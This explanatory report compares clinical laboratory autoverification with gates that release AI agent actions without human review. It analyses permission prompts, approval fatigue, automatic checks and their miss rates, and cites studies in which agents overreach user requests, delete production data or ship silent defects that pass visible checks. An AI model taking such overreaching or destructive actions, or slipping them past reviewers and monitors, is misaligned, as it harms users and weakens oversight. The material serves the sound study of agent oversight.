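# Deciding which AI agent outputs may be released without human review

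## Releasing results without review, in laboratories and in AI agents

In autoverification, computer rules release clinical laboratory results without a person reviewing each one. Laboratories adopted it because automated analysers produce results faster than staff can read them. AI agents have since created the same problem in other kinds of work. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. It can take more actions than anyone has time to check, so someone has to decide which ones may take effect without review.

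The same terms apply to laboratories and AI agents. *Release* means that an output takes effect or reaches its recipient without a person checking it. A *hold* keeps the output back until a person or a further check has dealt with it. The *release criterion* is the stated condition an output must meet to be released. The *gate* applies that criterion and can be a set of rules, a score threshold, or a second model.

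### From blood tube to report

A basic metabolic panel is a common group of blood tests that includes potassium, sodium, glucose and creatinine. When a doctor orders one for a patient, the order goes into the laboratory information system (LIS), which tracks the patient's identity, the tests requested and the results reported. A centrifuge separates the blood cells from the liquid around them, and an analyser measures each substance in that liquid. The analyser transmits these measurements and any error codes. Many models also transmit a measure of how much burst red cells, bile pigment or fat have spoiled the sample.

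All of this goes to middleware, the software between the analysers and the LIS. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the arrangement at a Turkish university hospital. The middleware takes patient and sample data from the LIS and results from the instruments, then applies the laboratory's rules. Results that break no rule go straight to the LIS, where the doctor can see them. The rest go to a clinical biochemistry specialist, with a note of the rule that stopped each one. Other laboratories place the rules differently. The Croatian guidance, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025), allows rules in the analyser's own software, in middleware, in the LIS or in a combination. It also distinguishes a gate that runs when a user clicks a button from one that releases each result as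 soon as the analysis ends, and requires that the second kind can be stopped at any time.

The gate holds or releases each result separately, rather than the whole sample. Titus (2022), reporting on the Mayo Clinic's central laboratory in the United States, gives the example of a sample whose red cells have burst. Burst cells leak potassium, which makes the potassium reading too high. The middleware holds that reading and releases the rest of the panel, and the laboratory asks for a fresh sample.

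Without autoverification, a person must review every one of these results. In *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, Gül, Özcan and colleagues describe a workflow in which a technician and then a clinical biochemist evaluate the results before they go to the ward. The reviewer checks for signs of a problem with the sample or the measurement, and may consider the patient's age and diagnosis, the time since collection, earlier results and any warnings from the analyser. Çinpolat calls the process subjective and heavily reliant on experience. It is also hard to sustain at high volume. The Mayo laboratory tests some 8,000 specimens a day, and its co-director, Darci Block, estimated that it produces about one result a second around the clock.

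Autoverification releases unremarkable results without review and leaves the unusual ones for people to check. Block told Titus that her laboratory tries to hold results that a technologist can act on, for example by checking the tube for a clot or repeating the test with a different volume.

### How the practice began, and the guidelines for it

Gül and colleagues trace the idea to an algorithm that Lindberg published more than fifty years ago for identifying critical results, those dangerous enough to need urgent medical attention. In 1988, the staff of a large hospital biochemistry laboratory, overwhelmed by checking, designed VALAB, a working system for everyday results. *The performance of the knowledge-based system VALAB revisited* (Valdiguie, 1996) reports that the program first handled a few biochemical tests, then forty-five, and later blood gases, haematology and coagulation as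 well.

Helsinki's university hospital laboratory has autoverified results from its main automation line since 2000. Suvisaari, Linko and colleagues (2005), in *Modulab AV*, compared how long automatic and manual verification took there. The median was 0 minutes for autoverified results and 8 minutes for those that staff verified by hand, and the 95th percentiles were 1 minute and 30 minutes. The researchers attributed the laboratory's high throughput more to technicians being free to do other work than to faster verification.

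Uptake was slow elsewhere. Marquardt (2015), who had spent more than ten years building such rules, reported that over 70 percent of the customers of Labsco, a laboratory supplier, had no autoverification. These customers cited a lack of technical staff, information systems that could not run complex rules, and inexperience.

Two guidelines from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a not-for-profit body that develops laboratory standards through expert consensus, explain how to release results without human review, a practice called autoverification. The first, *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (AUTO10, 2006), refers to the reviewer's habits of judgement as "mental algorithms" and explains how a laboratory can turn them into explicit logic, test that logic and maintain it. Under AUTO10's definition of autoverification, the laboratory's own medical staff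 must establish, document and test the criteria. The computer may release a result, pass it to a person, order a repeat, add a comment or start a follow-up test. AUTO10's simplest flowchart, for two markers of kidney function, ends by either autoverifying the results or notifying a technologist.

Under AUTO10 (Neeley et al., 2006), the laboratory director chooses the rules and is responsible for them. The guideline does not prescribe numerical limits. Its flowchart includes a check for whether the ratio of the two kidney markers is below 7 or above 25, but those figures are only an example. CLSI has since archived the guideline and no longer reviews it, but keeps it available as technically valid. The US Food and Drug Administration recognises it as a standard that can help satisfy a regulatory requirement.

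The second guideline, *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (AUTO15; Marquardt, Stang and colleagues, 2019), applies the method to seven disciplines, including chemistry, haematology and toxicology. It excludes transfusion medicine, microbiology, molecular medicine, anatomic pathology and bedside testing. Marquardt and colleagues also decline to give universal limits, because no single set of numbers suits every combination of instrument, reagent and patient population. For the same reason, they warn that rule sets bought from a vendor can be ineffective and even dangerous. In 2019, they found that laboratories still reviewed and released most results by hand. CLSI reaffirmed the guideline without changes in June 2025.

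AUTO15 also defines the autoverification rate as the share of all results released automatically, whichever samples they came from. The choice of unit can change the rate considerably. Çinpolat's laboratory had a rate of 71% when counted by result, but only 21% when counted by tube.

### From proposed action to effect

A language model produces text and cannot cancel an order or delete a file by itself. To act, it writes a tool call, which other software carries out. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls the software around the model the harness and lists approval gates among its parts.

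OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, gives an example of such a call. A customer-support agent receives a request to cancel order 123, and the model proposes a call to the cancellation tool. The developer has marked that tool as needing approval, so the harness does not run the call until it is approved. The harness records an interruption and returns the pending call with a saved state of the run. A person or a written policy then approves or rejects the call, and the harness resumes the run from where it stopped. If the decision takes a long time, the developer can store the saved state and resume the run later.

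The harness, not the model, controls whether a model's call runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program enforces the permission rules, and Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program allows. A laboratory divides the work in much the same way, in that the analyser produces the number and rules separate from the measurement determine whether the laboratory releases it.

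In Claude Code, the settings determine who or what approves an action. In Manual mode, the program asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Another mode lets the agent edit files in its working directory without asking, and Anthropic recommends it for users who prefer to review changes afterwards. Under the definitions above, those edits count as released because they take effect before the user reviews them.

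The timing of review matters more for agents than for laboratories. When a technologist looks at a potassium value, the measurement is finished but nobody has acted on it yet, so a single check can cover the complete work before it has any consequences. An agent's task seldom has such a moment. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that must add a feature to a large code base, run the tests and open a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to accept the change. The maintainers can review the finished change before it enters the project, but any commands the agent ran along the way have already taken effect, and the pull request may not show them.

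OpenAI therefore separates checks on tool calls from checks on the final output, and advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. In the support example, a check on the agent's closing message to the customer would come too late to save the order. Review after the fact works well when the reviewer can see and undo every change. Claude Code's file-editing mode mostly meets this condition, because users can list the changes with the version-control program git. But the mode also lets the agent delete files in the working directory, and the list omits deletions of files that git was never tracking.

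### Four outcomes

An output is either sound or faulty, and the gate either releases it or holds it. The table shows the four combinations for an invented class of 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty.

| | Released | Held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7,980 | 1,920 (false holds) | 9,900 |
| Faulty | 20 (false releases) | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The *release rate* is the share of all outputs that the gate releases (8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%). The *miss rate* is the share of faulty outputs that it releases (20 out of 100, or 20%). The *released-output error rate* is the share of released outputs that are faulty (20 out of 8,000, or 0.25%). A false release is also called an escaped error.

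The released-output error rate and the miss rate are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. Suppose a different class of 10,000 outputs contains only 25 faulty ones, and a gate releases everything without checking. Its released-output error rate is again 0.25%, but its miss rate is 100%. People who receive the outputs could not tell the two gates apart by counting errors. But if there were four times as many faulty outputs and the miss rates stayed the same, the first gate would stop 320 of 400, while the second would release all 100.

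The gate's log is enough to calculate the release rate. The other two rates require the number of faulty outputs among those released without review. Someone has to check the released outputs afterward to get that number, and it depends on who checks. Gül and colleagues had seven laboratory professionals judge 328 patient reports, 255 of which their gate had released. One reviewer would have rejected 6 of the released reports, and another would have rejected 45. If a report counts as faulty whenever the reviewer rejected it, the gate's miss rate is 16% by the first reviewer's judgments and 47% by the second's. A rejection doesn't prove an error, so neither figure can be taken as the true miss rate.

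Gül and colleagues call a report a "true positive" when the gate and the reviewer both accept it, so their "sensitivity" is the share of acceptable reports that the gate released. A reader who takes "positive" to mean that the gate detected a fault would misinterpret this figure. The miss rate, which is the share of unacceptable reports that the gate released, is one minus their specificity.

Each of these rates depends on both the gate and the class of outputs it was applied to. In a laboratory the class is narrow. Marquardt's 2015 method derives a separate algorithm for each test from one written for the model of analyser, and AUTO15 adds that the suitable limits vary with the patients. For an agent, the class might be cancellations of orders that have not yet shipped, or edits within one folder. The table also leaves out the consequences of a false release. A doctor who doubts a potassium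 value can ask for another sample, whereas a company may never recover a payment that its agent sent to the wrong account. Before releasing a class of outputs without review, both laboratories and people using agents need to know at least how often those outputs are wrong, whether the gate can detect the faults, and what an undetected fault would do.

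## What human review catches

The main argument for releasing outputs without human review is that reviewers were not catching much anyway. In full it runs:

1. Routine human review catches few errors.
2. An automatic gate catches more.
3. Catching errors is what review is for.
4. So replacing review with the gate loses nothing.

The argument's conclusion could be false even if its premises are true, because a gate could stop 90 of 100 errors and still miss the 10 that a person would have stopped. Separate catch rates for the gate and the reviewer can't rule this out. Ruling it out requires testing both on the same errors and counting how many both catch.

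### One dangerous command each

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's automatic check.

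The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automatic check stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to calculate how many both stopped and how many neither stopped.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

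For these commands, the table provides most of the evidence that the argument lacked. Keeping the reviewer alongside the check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, lowering the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed, stopping only 5.2% of them, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the check stopped. If they had done equally well on both groups, they would have caught about 16 of the check's 116 misses instead of 6.

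Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. Anthropic's figures fit that hypothesis but don't confirm it, because each tester met only one dangerous command. The decline therefore compares different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

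### Do the testers resemble working developers?

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the post that made auto mode the default. It designed the check to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so a test made of clearly dangerous commands suits the check well. The results might be very different for a harmless-looking edit to the wrong file. Anthropic also doesn't say in the post how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, so we can't rule out that it blocked many of them, since a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

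The testers were not working on their own code either. They had no project to lose and knew less about which commands were normal for the code, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. We can't tell from the experiment which effect was larger.

Figures from real use help only a little in measuring what reviewers catch. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. But the company acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which an attentive reviewer would also approve. The approval rate is a release rate, so we can't tell from it how many of the approved commands were dangerous.

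Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to permit almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. According to the paper, users did this because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

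This is usually called approval fatigue, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes as users no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Tiredness is only part of the cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Users who stop approving individual actions may still supervise their agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. Still, for someone who has switched off the approval prompts, the realistic alternative to a gate is no check at all before the agent acts.

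Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, meant a score of 7 or more out of 10. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level the company tested.

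These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose serious unrequested harm occurs in 24 of every 100,000 sessions in both modes, and the pipeline flags all 24. If it flags 381 of every 100,000 manual sessions but 1,000 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also attract flags, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. These numbers are invented, but without the real flagging rates nobody can rule out a similar effect. The users also differed. Auto mode was not yet the default, so people who chose it may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little independent support.

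### When the reviewer has something to judge

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They evidently push back when a request seems worth reviewing. Some of those rejections will reflect preferences rather than caught errors, since a developer can turn down a sound plan in favor of one that suits the project better. Even so, the contrast counts against any general claim that people approve whatever an agent proposes.

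A plan also gives the reviewer more information than a typical approval prompt. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

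Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much reviewers benefit from better information in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an external auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request itself doesn't reveal the problem. The researchers assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four versions of the approval screen, 20 to each, and every volunteer judged six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones.

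| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

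Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The effect of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. Better review also took longer. At the median times, fifty decisions would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 with the stated consequence. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to stay suspicious than a developer who sees one dangerous command in a long session.

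People were no more selective when asked to approve fewer actions in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In another group, a model allowed 8 actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached. Participants in this group blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions and approved the rest.

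Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Among participants asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 let the agent telephone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 of 34 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan's figures therefore include both inattentive approvals and approvals of actions that people didn't mind. They also show that asking people to approve actions one by one can stop well over 13.6% of unwanted ones when the session is short and each action comes with a plain description.

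Reviewers of finished code did somewhat better than Anthropic's testers, but they were usually confident even when they missed a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers were given tasks in which a coding agent sometimes produced a silent defect, meaning code that passed the visible checks but violated a requirement. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem when people review records of an agent's steps. A clearer display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

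In one setting, human review removed most errors. *For the record*, a narrative review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those drafts, so reviewers who looked for them were likely to find some, and editing a text requires more reading than clicking a button. The claim that routine review catches few errors therefore holds best for rare faults hidden in a stream of terse prompts, which is how agents most often ask for approval.

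### Reviewers in laboratories and clinics

Laboratory reviewers are trained for the task, yet they disagree about which results to hold. The seven professionals at Hatay Mustafa Kemal University in Turkey, whose widely differing verdicts on 328 reports came up earlier, were two medical biochemists, two research assistant doctors and three technicians. Gül and colleagues compared their decisions with those of the laboratory's rules, using Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

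κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Reviewer 7, for instance, agreed with the rules on 83% of the reports. But both released most reports, so chance alone would have produced 72% agreement, and κ is only 0.39.

| Reviewer | Would have held, of 255 the rules released | Would have released, of 73 the rules held | Total the reviewer would have held | κ with the rules |
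|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 27 | 58 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 6 | 42 | 37 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 21 | 26 | 68 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 21 | 31 | 63 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 45 | 23 | 95 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 15 | 43 | 45 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 8 | 48 | 33 | 0.39 |

Each κ compares one reviewer with the rules, so none directly measures agreement between reviewers, but the totals give a lower bound on how much two reviewers disagreed. Reviewer 5 would have held 95 reports and reviewer 7 only 33, so they must have judged at least 62 reports differently, nearly a fifth of the set.

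The reviewers' agreement with the rules, which Gül and colleagues treat as evidence that the rules are valid, is weak evidence because the reviewers are too inconsistent to serve as a standard. The study does show that a result's chance of being held depends on which reviewer is on duty. But the reports were old, so the laboratory could not retest the disputed samples to find out who was right.

The same difficulty affects a comparison from clinical notes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a census of errors in notes written by AI scribes, cites a preprint by Bergman and colleagues on 385 paired consultations in five countries. Unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Bergman and colleagues were all affiliated with the vendor whose product they evaluated.

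A reviewer can find more errors by applying a stricter standard, so this result may not repeat Anthropic's finding that people catch a fraction of what a machine catches. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instructions to a model that was checking possible errors, the share it accepted as real rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Clinicians can't easily settle which errors are real either. In another preprint by Bergman and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only fair (0.24 after correcting for chance). *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists reached slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist served as the reference.

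Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters planted the fault and knew which prompt contained it. The experiment has limits, but it gives much stronger support than the clinical comparison for the claim that a gate can catch more than a reviewer does.

### Accountability and learning

Review also determines who is responsible for an output. Fox and colleagues explain that in Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device because a clinician reviews the summary. A clinic that dropped the review because it caught few errors could also change the product's legal status.

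But a reviewer's approval is a poor basis for accountability if the reviewer had no real control. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that responsibility belongs only where control exists, and that a review is only advisory if the action can still run after a rejection. A permission prompt formally gives the reviewer control, since refusing it stops the command. In practice, someone who sees only `python3 setup.py` has little basis for refusing, and becomes answerable for code the prompt didn't show.

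Under AUTO10, the laboratory director answers for the release rules, so accountability does not depend on someone looking at every result. An organisation that runs agents could likewise name a person who answers for its release criterion. That person would need records of what the agents did, and these are often missing. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. The need for accountability is therefore an objection to removing review if nobody is in charge of the release criterion, but a much weaker objection to release criteria in general.

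Anthropic makes an exception to the argument's conclusion for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves in these cases, because auto mode doesn't eliminate risk.

Reviewers may also learn from reviewing. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", in which automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. One person they interviewed said that their coding skills were "getting rusty". If a gate sends people only the hardest cases, they may similarly become worse at recognising what is wrong with unusual outputs because they no longer handle ordinary ones.

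The programming experiment offers some evidence that reviewers can improve. Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and, after seeing how their solutions had performed, 51.4% in the second. Everyone received this feedback, so the improvement could have come from the feedback, from practice, or from both. Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the silent defect.

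Permission prompts give developers practice at reviewing but little feedback, because developers seldom find out whether they were right to approve a command. Reviewers would probably learn more from closely checking a small sample of released outputs, and then being told what they missed, than from approving every action. The sample would also help the organisation estimate the gate's miss rate.

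## How release rules are written

A laboratory's release criterion is a list of rules. In the Croatian guidance, Rimac and colleagues give all rules equal standing and require a result to meet every one. *Combined strategy of knowledge-based rule selection and historical data percentile-based range determination* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai that had 359 rules for 60 tests and sent a report to a person if it broke any of them.

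Adding a condition to a gate never releases an output that the gate would otherwise hold. It can lower the miss rate but not raise it, and it also causes more false holds, which add up quickly as conditions are added. For example, a reference range usually covers 95% of healthy people, so if a healthy person has 20 unrelated tests, the chance that at least one result falls outside its range is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Çinpolat cites this figure to help explain why so few tubes at the Turkish hospital had every result released.

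Like AUTO10, Marquardt and colleagues derive the conditions from reviewers' habits. For each habit, the laboratory writes down what detail reviewers look for, how they respond to it, and whether software could detect the detail and start the follow-up. The laboratory may also add conditions based on its own experience. If many low results for one test turn out to come from clotted samples, for example, it may hold every low result for that test until someone has looked for a clot.

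### One potassium result, check by check

Suppose an adult's potassium reading is 5.3 mmol/L. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Check | Condition for release | This sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control | Control samples within limits in the past 24 hours | Within limits 5 hours ago | Pass |
| Analyser flags | No error code | None | Pass |
| Interference indices | Haemolysis index of 50 or less; icterus and lipaemia also low | Haemolysis 20, others low | Pass |
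| Measuring range | 1.5 to 10.0 mmol/L | 5.3 | Pass |
| Limit check | 3.2 to 5.4 mmol/L | 5.3 | Pass |
| Consistency check | Not above 7.0 with calcium below 8 mg/dL | 5.3, with calcium 9.4 | Pass |
| Critical value | Above 2.8 and below 6.2 mmol/L | 5.3 | Pass |

The gate releases the result, but it would hold the result if the haemolysis index were 80 and everything else were unchanged. Many laboratories also run a delta check, which compares the result with the patient's earlier ones.

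Quality control comes first because a faulty analyser can make every result wrong. Staff regularly check the analyser by measuring control material of known concentration. In the laboratory that Gül and colleagues describe, the middleware stops all automatic release if a control result breaks a rule or if there has been no control result for 24 hours. Beaumont Hospitals' *Auto/Calculation Verification Procedure* (2023) requires a supervisor's approval before any patient result is released after a control failure.

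The analyser flags problems with a particular measurement, such as a clot, too little sample, or residue carried over from the previous tube. The interference indices measure burst red cells (haemolysis), bile pigment (icterus) and fat (lipaemia). Red cells contain about twenty times as much potassium as plasma, so potassium needs a strict haemolysis threshold. The rules in Beaumont Laboratory's *Autoverification on Abbott Chemistry Analyzer* (2019) hold potassium when the haemolysis index exceeds 50, but albumin only when it exceeds 200. Above 500, they hold every test.

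A single threshold per test can still be too crude. Burst cells also release AST, an enzyme used to assess the liver, but the extra amount matters less when the patient's AST is already high. The Mayo laboratory therefore allowed a higher haemolysis index at higher AST concentrations. Titus reports that the share of AST samples the laboratory had to reject and collect again fell from 8.1% to 1.5%, which avoided 708 new collections in about a year.

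An analyser's measuring range is the span of values it can measure reliably. If a result is above the range, the analyser or staff dilute the sample and measure it again. Results below the range are not necessarily a problem. Çinpolat's laboratory at first held very low readings of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, for review, but changed the rule because healthy people have very little of the protein.

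Consistency checks flag results that do not fit together. Some blood tubes contain potassium EDTA, which prevents clotting by binding calcium. If it gets into the wrong sample, the potassium reading rises and the calcium reading falls. The consistency rule in the table detects this pattern. The limit check already holds any potassium above 5.4, so the consistency rule never holds anything new, but it gives the reviewer reason to suspect contamination. Slight contamination that raised potassium from 3.9 to 4.8 could pass every check in the table.

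Such rules are also easy to get wrong. Çinpolat gives the calcium threshold as 8 mg/dL, which is about 2 mmol/L. Gül and colleagues give it as 8 mmol/L, probably because of a misprint in the unit. That is more than three times the normal concentration, so practically every patient would meet the condition. A release rule with this error would label practically every potassium result above 7 as EDTA contamination.

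Zhu and colleagues distinguish rules based on definitions from rules based on statistics. Direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so if the direct reading is higher than the total, at least one of them is wrong. By contrast, the ratio of creatinine to urea was between 7 and 35 in the middle 95% of the hospital's past reports, so a ratio of 40 is unusual but may be correct.

### Choosing a limit

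Whether a potassium of 5.3 passes the limit check depends on how the laboratory sets its limits. Gül and colleagues compared three methods on past results. The first uses the manufacturer's reference range. The second widens that range by the total allowable error, the largest measurement error acceptable for the test. The third accepts anything between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the laboratory's own 2019 results, after removing outliers.

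| Method | Potassium limits (illustrative) | A result of 5.3 | Potassium results released | LDL cholesterol results released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference range | 3.5–5.1 | Hold | 64% | 42% |
| Reference range ± allowable error | 3.2–5.4 | Release | 68% | 63% |
| 2nd to 98th percentile | 3.1–5.6 | Release | 68% | 93% |

The percentages are from Gül and colleagues and reflect the whole rule set. Percentile limits should exclude only about 4% of results, or slightly more once outliers are removed, but the gate held 32% of potassium results. Most of those must have failed some other check, so widening the limits further would have released few more. For LDL cholesterol, the reference range caused most of the holds. Gül and colleagues suspect that local diet and genetics put many patients outside it.

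All three methods measure how unusual a result is, not how likely it is to be wrong, so they can fail a correct result from a very ill patient and will pass a wrong one that falls within the limits. Çinpolat's laboratory discovered this while testing its rules, after widening the limits for electrolytes, including potassium and sodium, by the allowable error. Unstable voltage and changes in water conductivity shifted some results slightly, and the gate kept approving them until staff noticed during manual review. The laboratory then went back to the plain reference range for those tests.

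Wider limits save reviewers' time but let more faults through. Zhu and colleagues measured this tradeoff by applying two versions of the Zhongshan rules to 20,996 reports from 20 hospitals. One version used limits set by experienced staff, and the other used limits taken from past results. An expert panel would have held 1,808 of the reports.

| Limits set by | Held, though the panel would have released | Released, though the panel would have held |
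|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff | 8,997 | 203 |
| Past results | 4,780 | 412 |

The limits based on past results avoided about 20 unnecessary reviews for each additional report released against the panel's judgment. Zhu and colleagues consider their final system, which also rearranged the checks, about as effective as the old one. That assessment is generous, because the share of panel-rejected reports that were released rose from 11% to 24%.

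A laboratory can also set limits by how dangerous a value is. Beaumont Laboratory's potassium limits were 2.7 and 6.1, so its gate would release a reading of 5.9, which is clearly abnormal but plausible, while Çinpolat's gate would hold it. Beaumont also varied some limits by age, with an upper glucose limit of 180 mg/dL for children under two and 450 mg/dL for adults.

### How Iowa's rules grew

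The University of Iowa's core chemistry laboratory started with rudimentary rules in its information system and built up extensive rules over 13 years, mostly in middleware (Krasowski, Davis and colleagues, 2014, *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center*). Laboratory staff wrote the rules with some help from the vendor. In Data Innovations' *Webinar Q&A*, they recall starting cautiously in 2005 with a few limited rules and two or three people, later four.

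The release rate rose from 40% to 99.5% over the 13 years. Adding conditions can never raise the release rate, so the laboratory must also have loosened or replaced older ones. More specific rules make this possible. For example, a laboratory that can recognise a contaminated sample has less reason to hold every high potassium result.

Some of Iowa's rules caught very rare errors. One flagged samples whose albumin exceeded their total protein, which is impossible because albumin is part of the total. The usual cause was a short sample or a bubble that the analyser had failed to detect. Checking each result against its own limits can easily miss this error. Under Beaumont Laboratory's limits, for example, an albumin of 4.8 g/dL and a total protein of 4.6 g/dL would both pass. Another Iowa rule compared total bilirubin with the icterus index, which estimates the same pigment optically. A large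 difference usually meant that an abnormal antibody in the patient's blood had interfered with the bilirubin test. Rules like these may catch only a few errors a year, but they seldom fire, so they add little to reviewers' work.

### Results that laboratories always hold

Many laboratories hold every critical value for manual review. Gül and colleagues' laboratory has a technician verify the result and phone the clinician at once, and Rimac and colleagues also recommend manual validation. An error in a critical value could lead to urgent treatment that the patient doesn't need. Holding these results also ensures that a member of staff sees them and makes the call. This adds little work, because critical values made up only about 2% of the results that Gül and colleagues' gate held.

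Holding a critical value for review delays the results doctors need most urgently. University of Iowa Hospitals and Clinics releases a high percentage of its critical values automatically and treats the phone call as a separate duty. Its system alerts staff when they must call, and the laboratory audits whether they did. The hospital's *Critical Laboratory Tests and Values* sets the critical limits for adult potassium at 2.8 and 6.2 mEq/L. According to CAP Today, a laboratory may release a critical value before or after notifying the clinician. But if its policy is to confirm critical results by repeating the test, it should hold the first result until the repeat confirms it.

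A more general way to decide what to hold is to rank possible failures by the harm they could do. Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić, in *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results* (2024), used Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, a method from engineering. In its usual form, staff score each failure on three scales and multiply the scores:

risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

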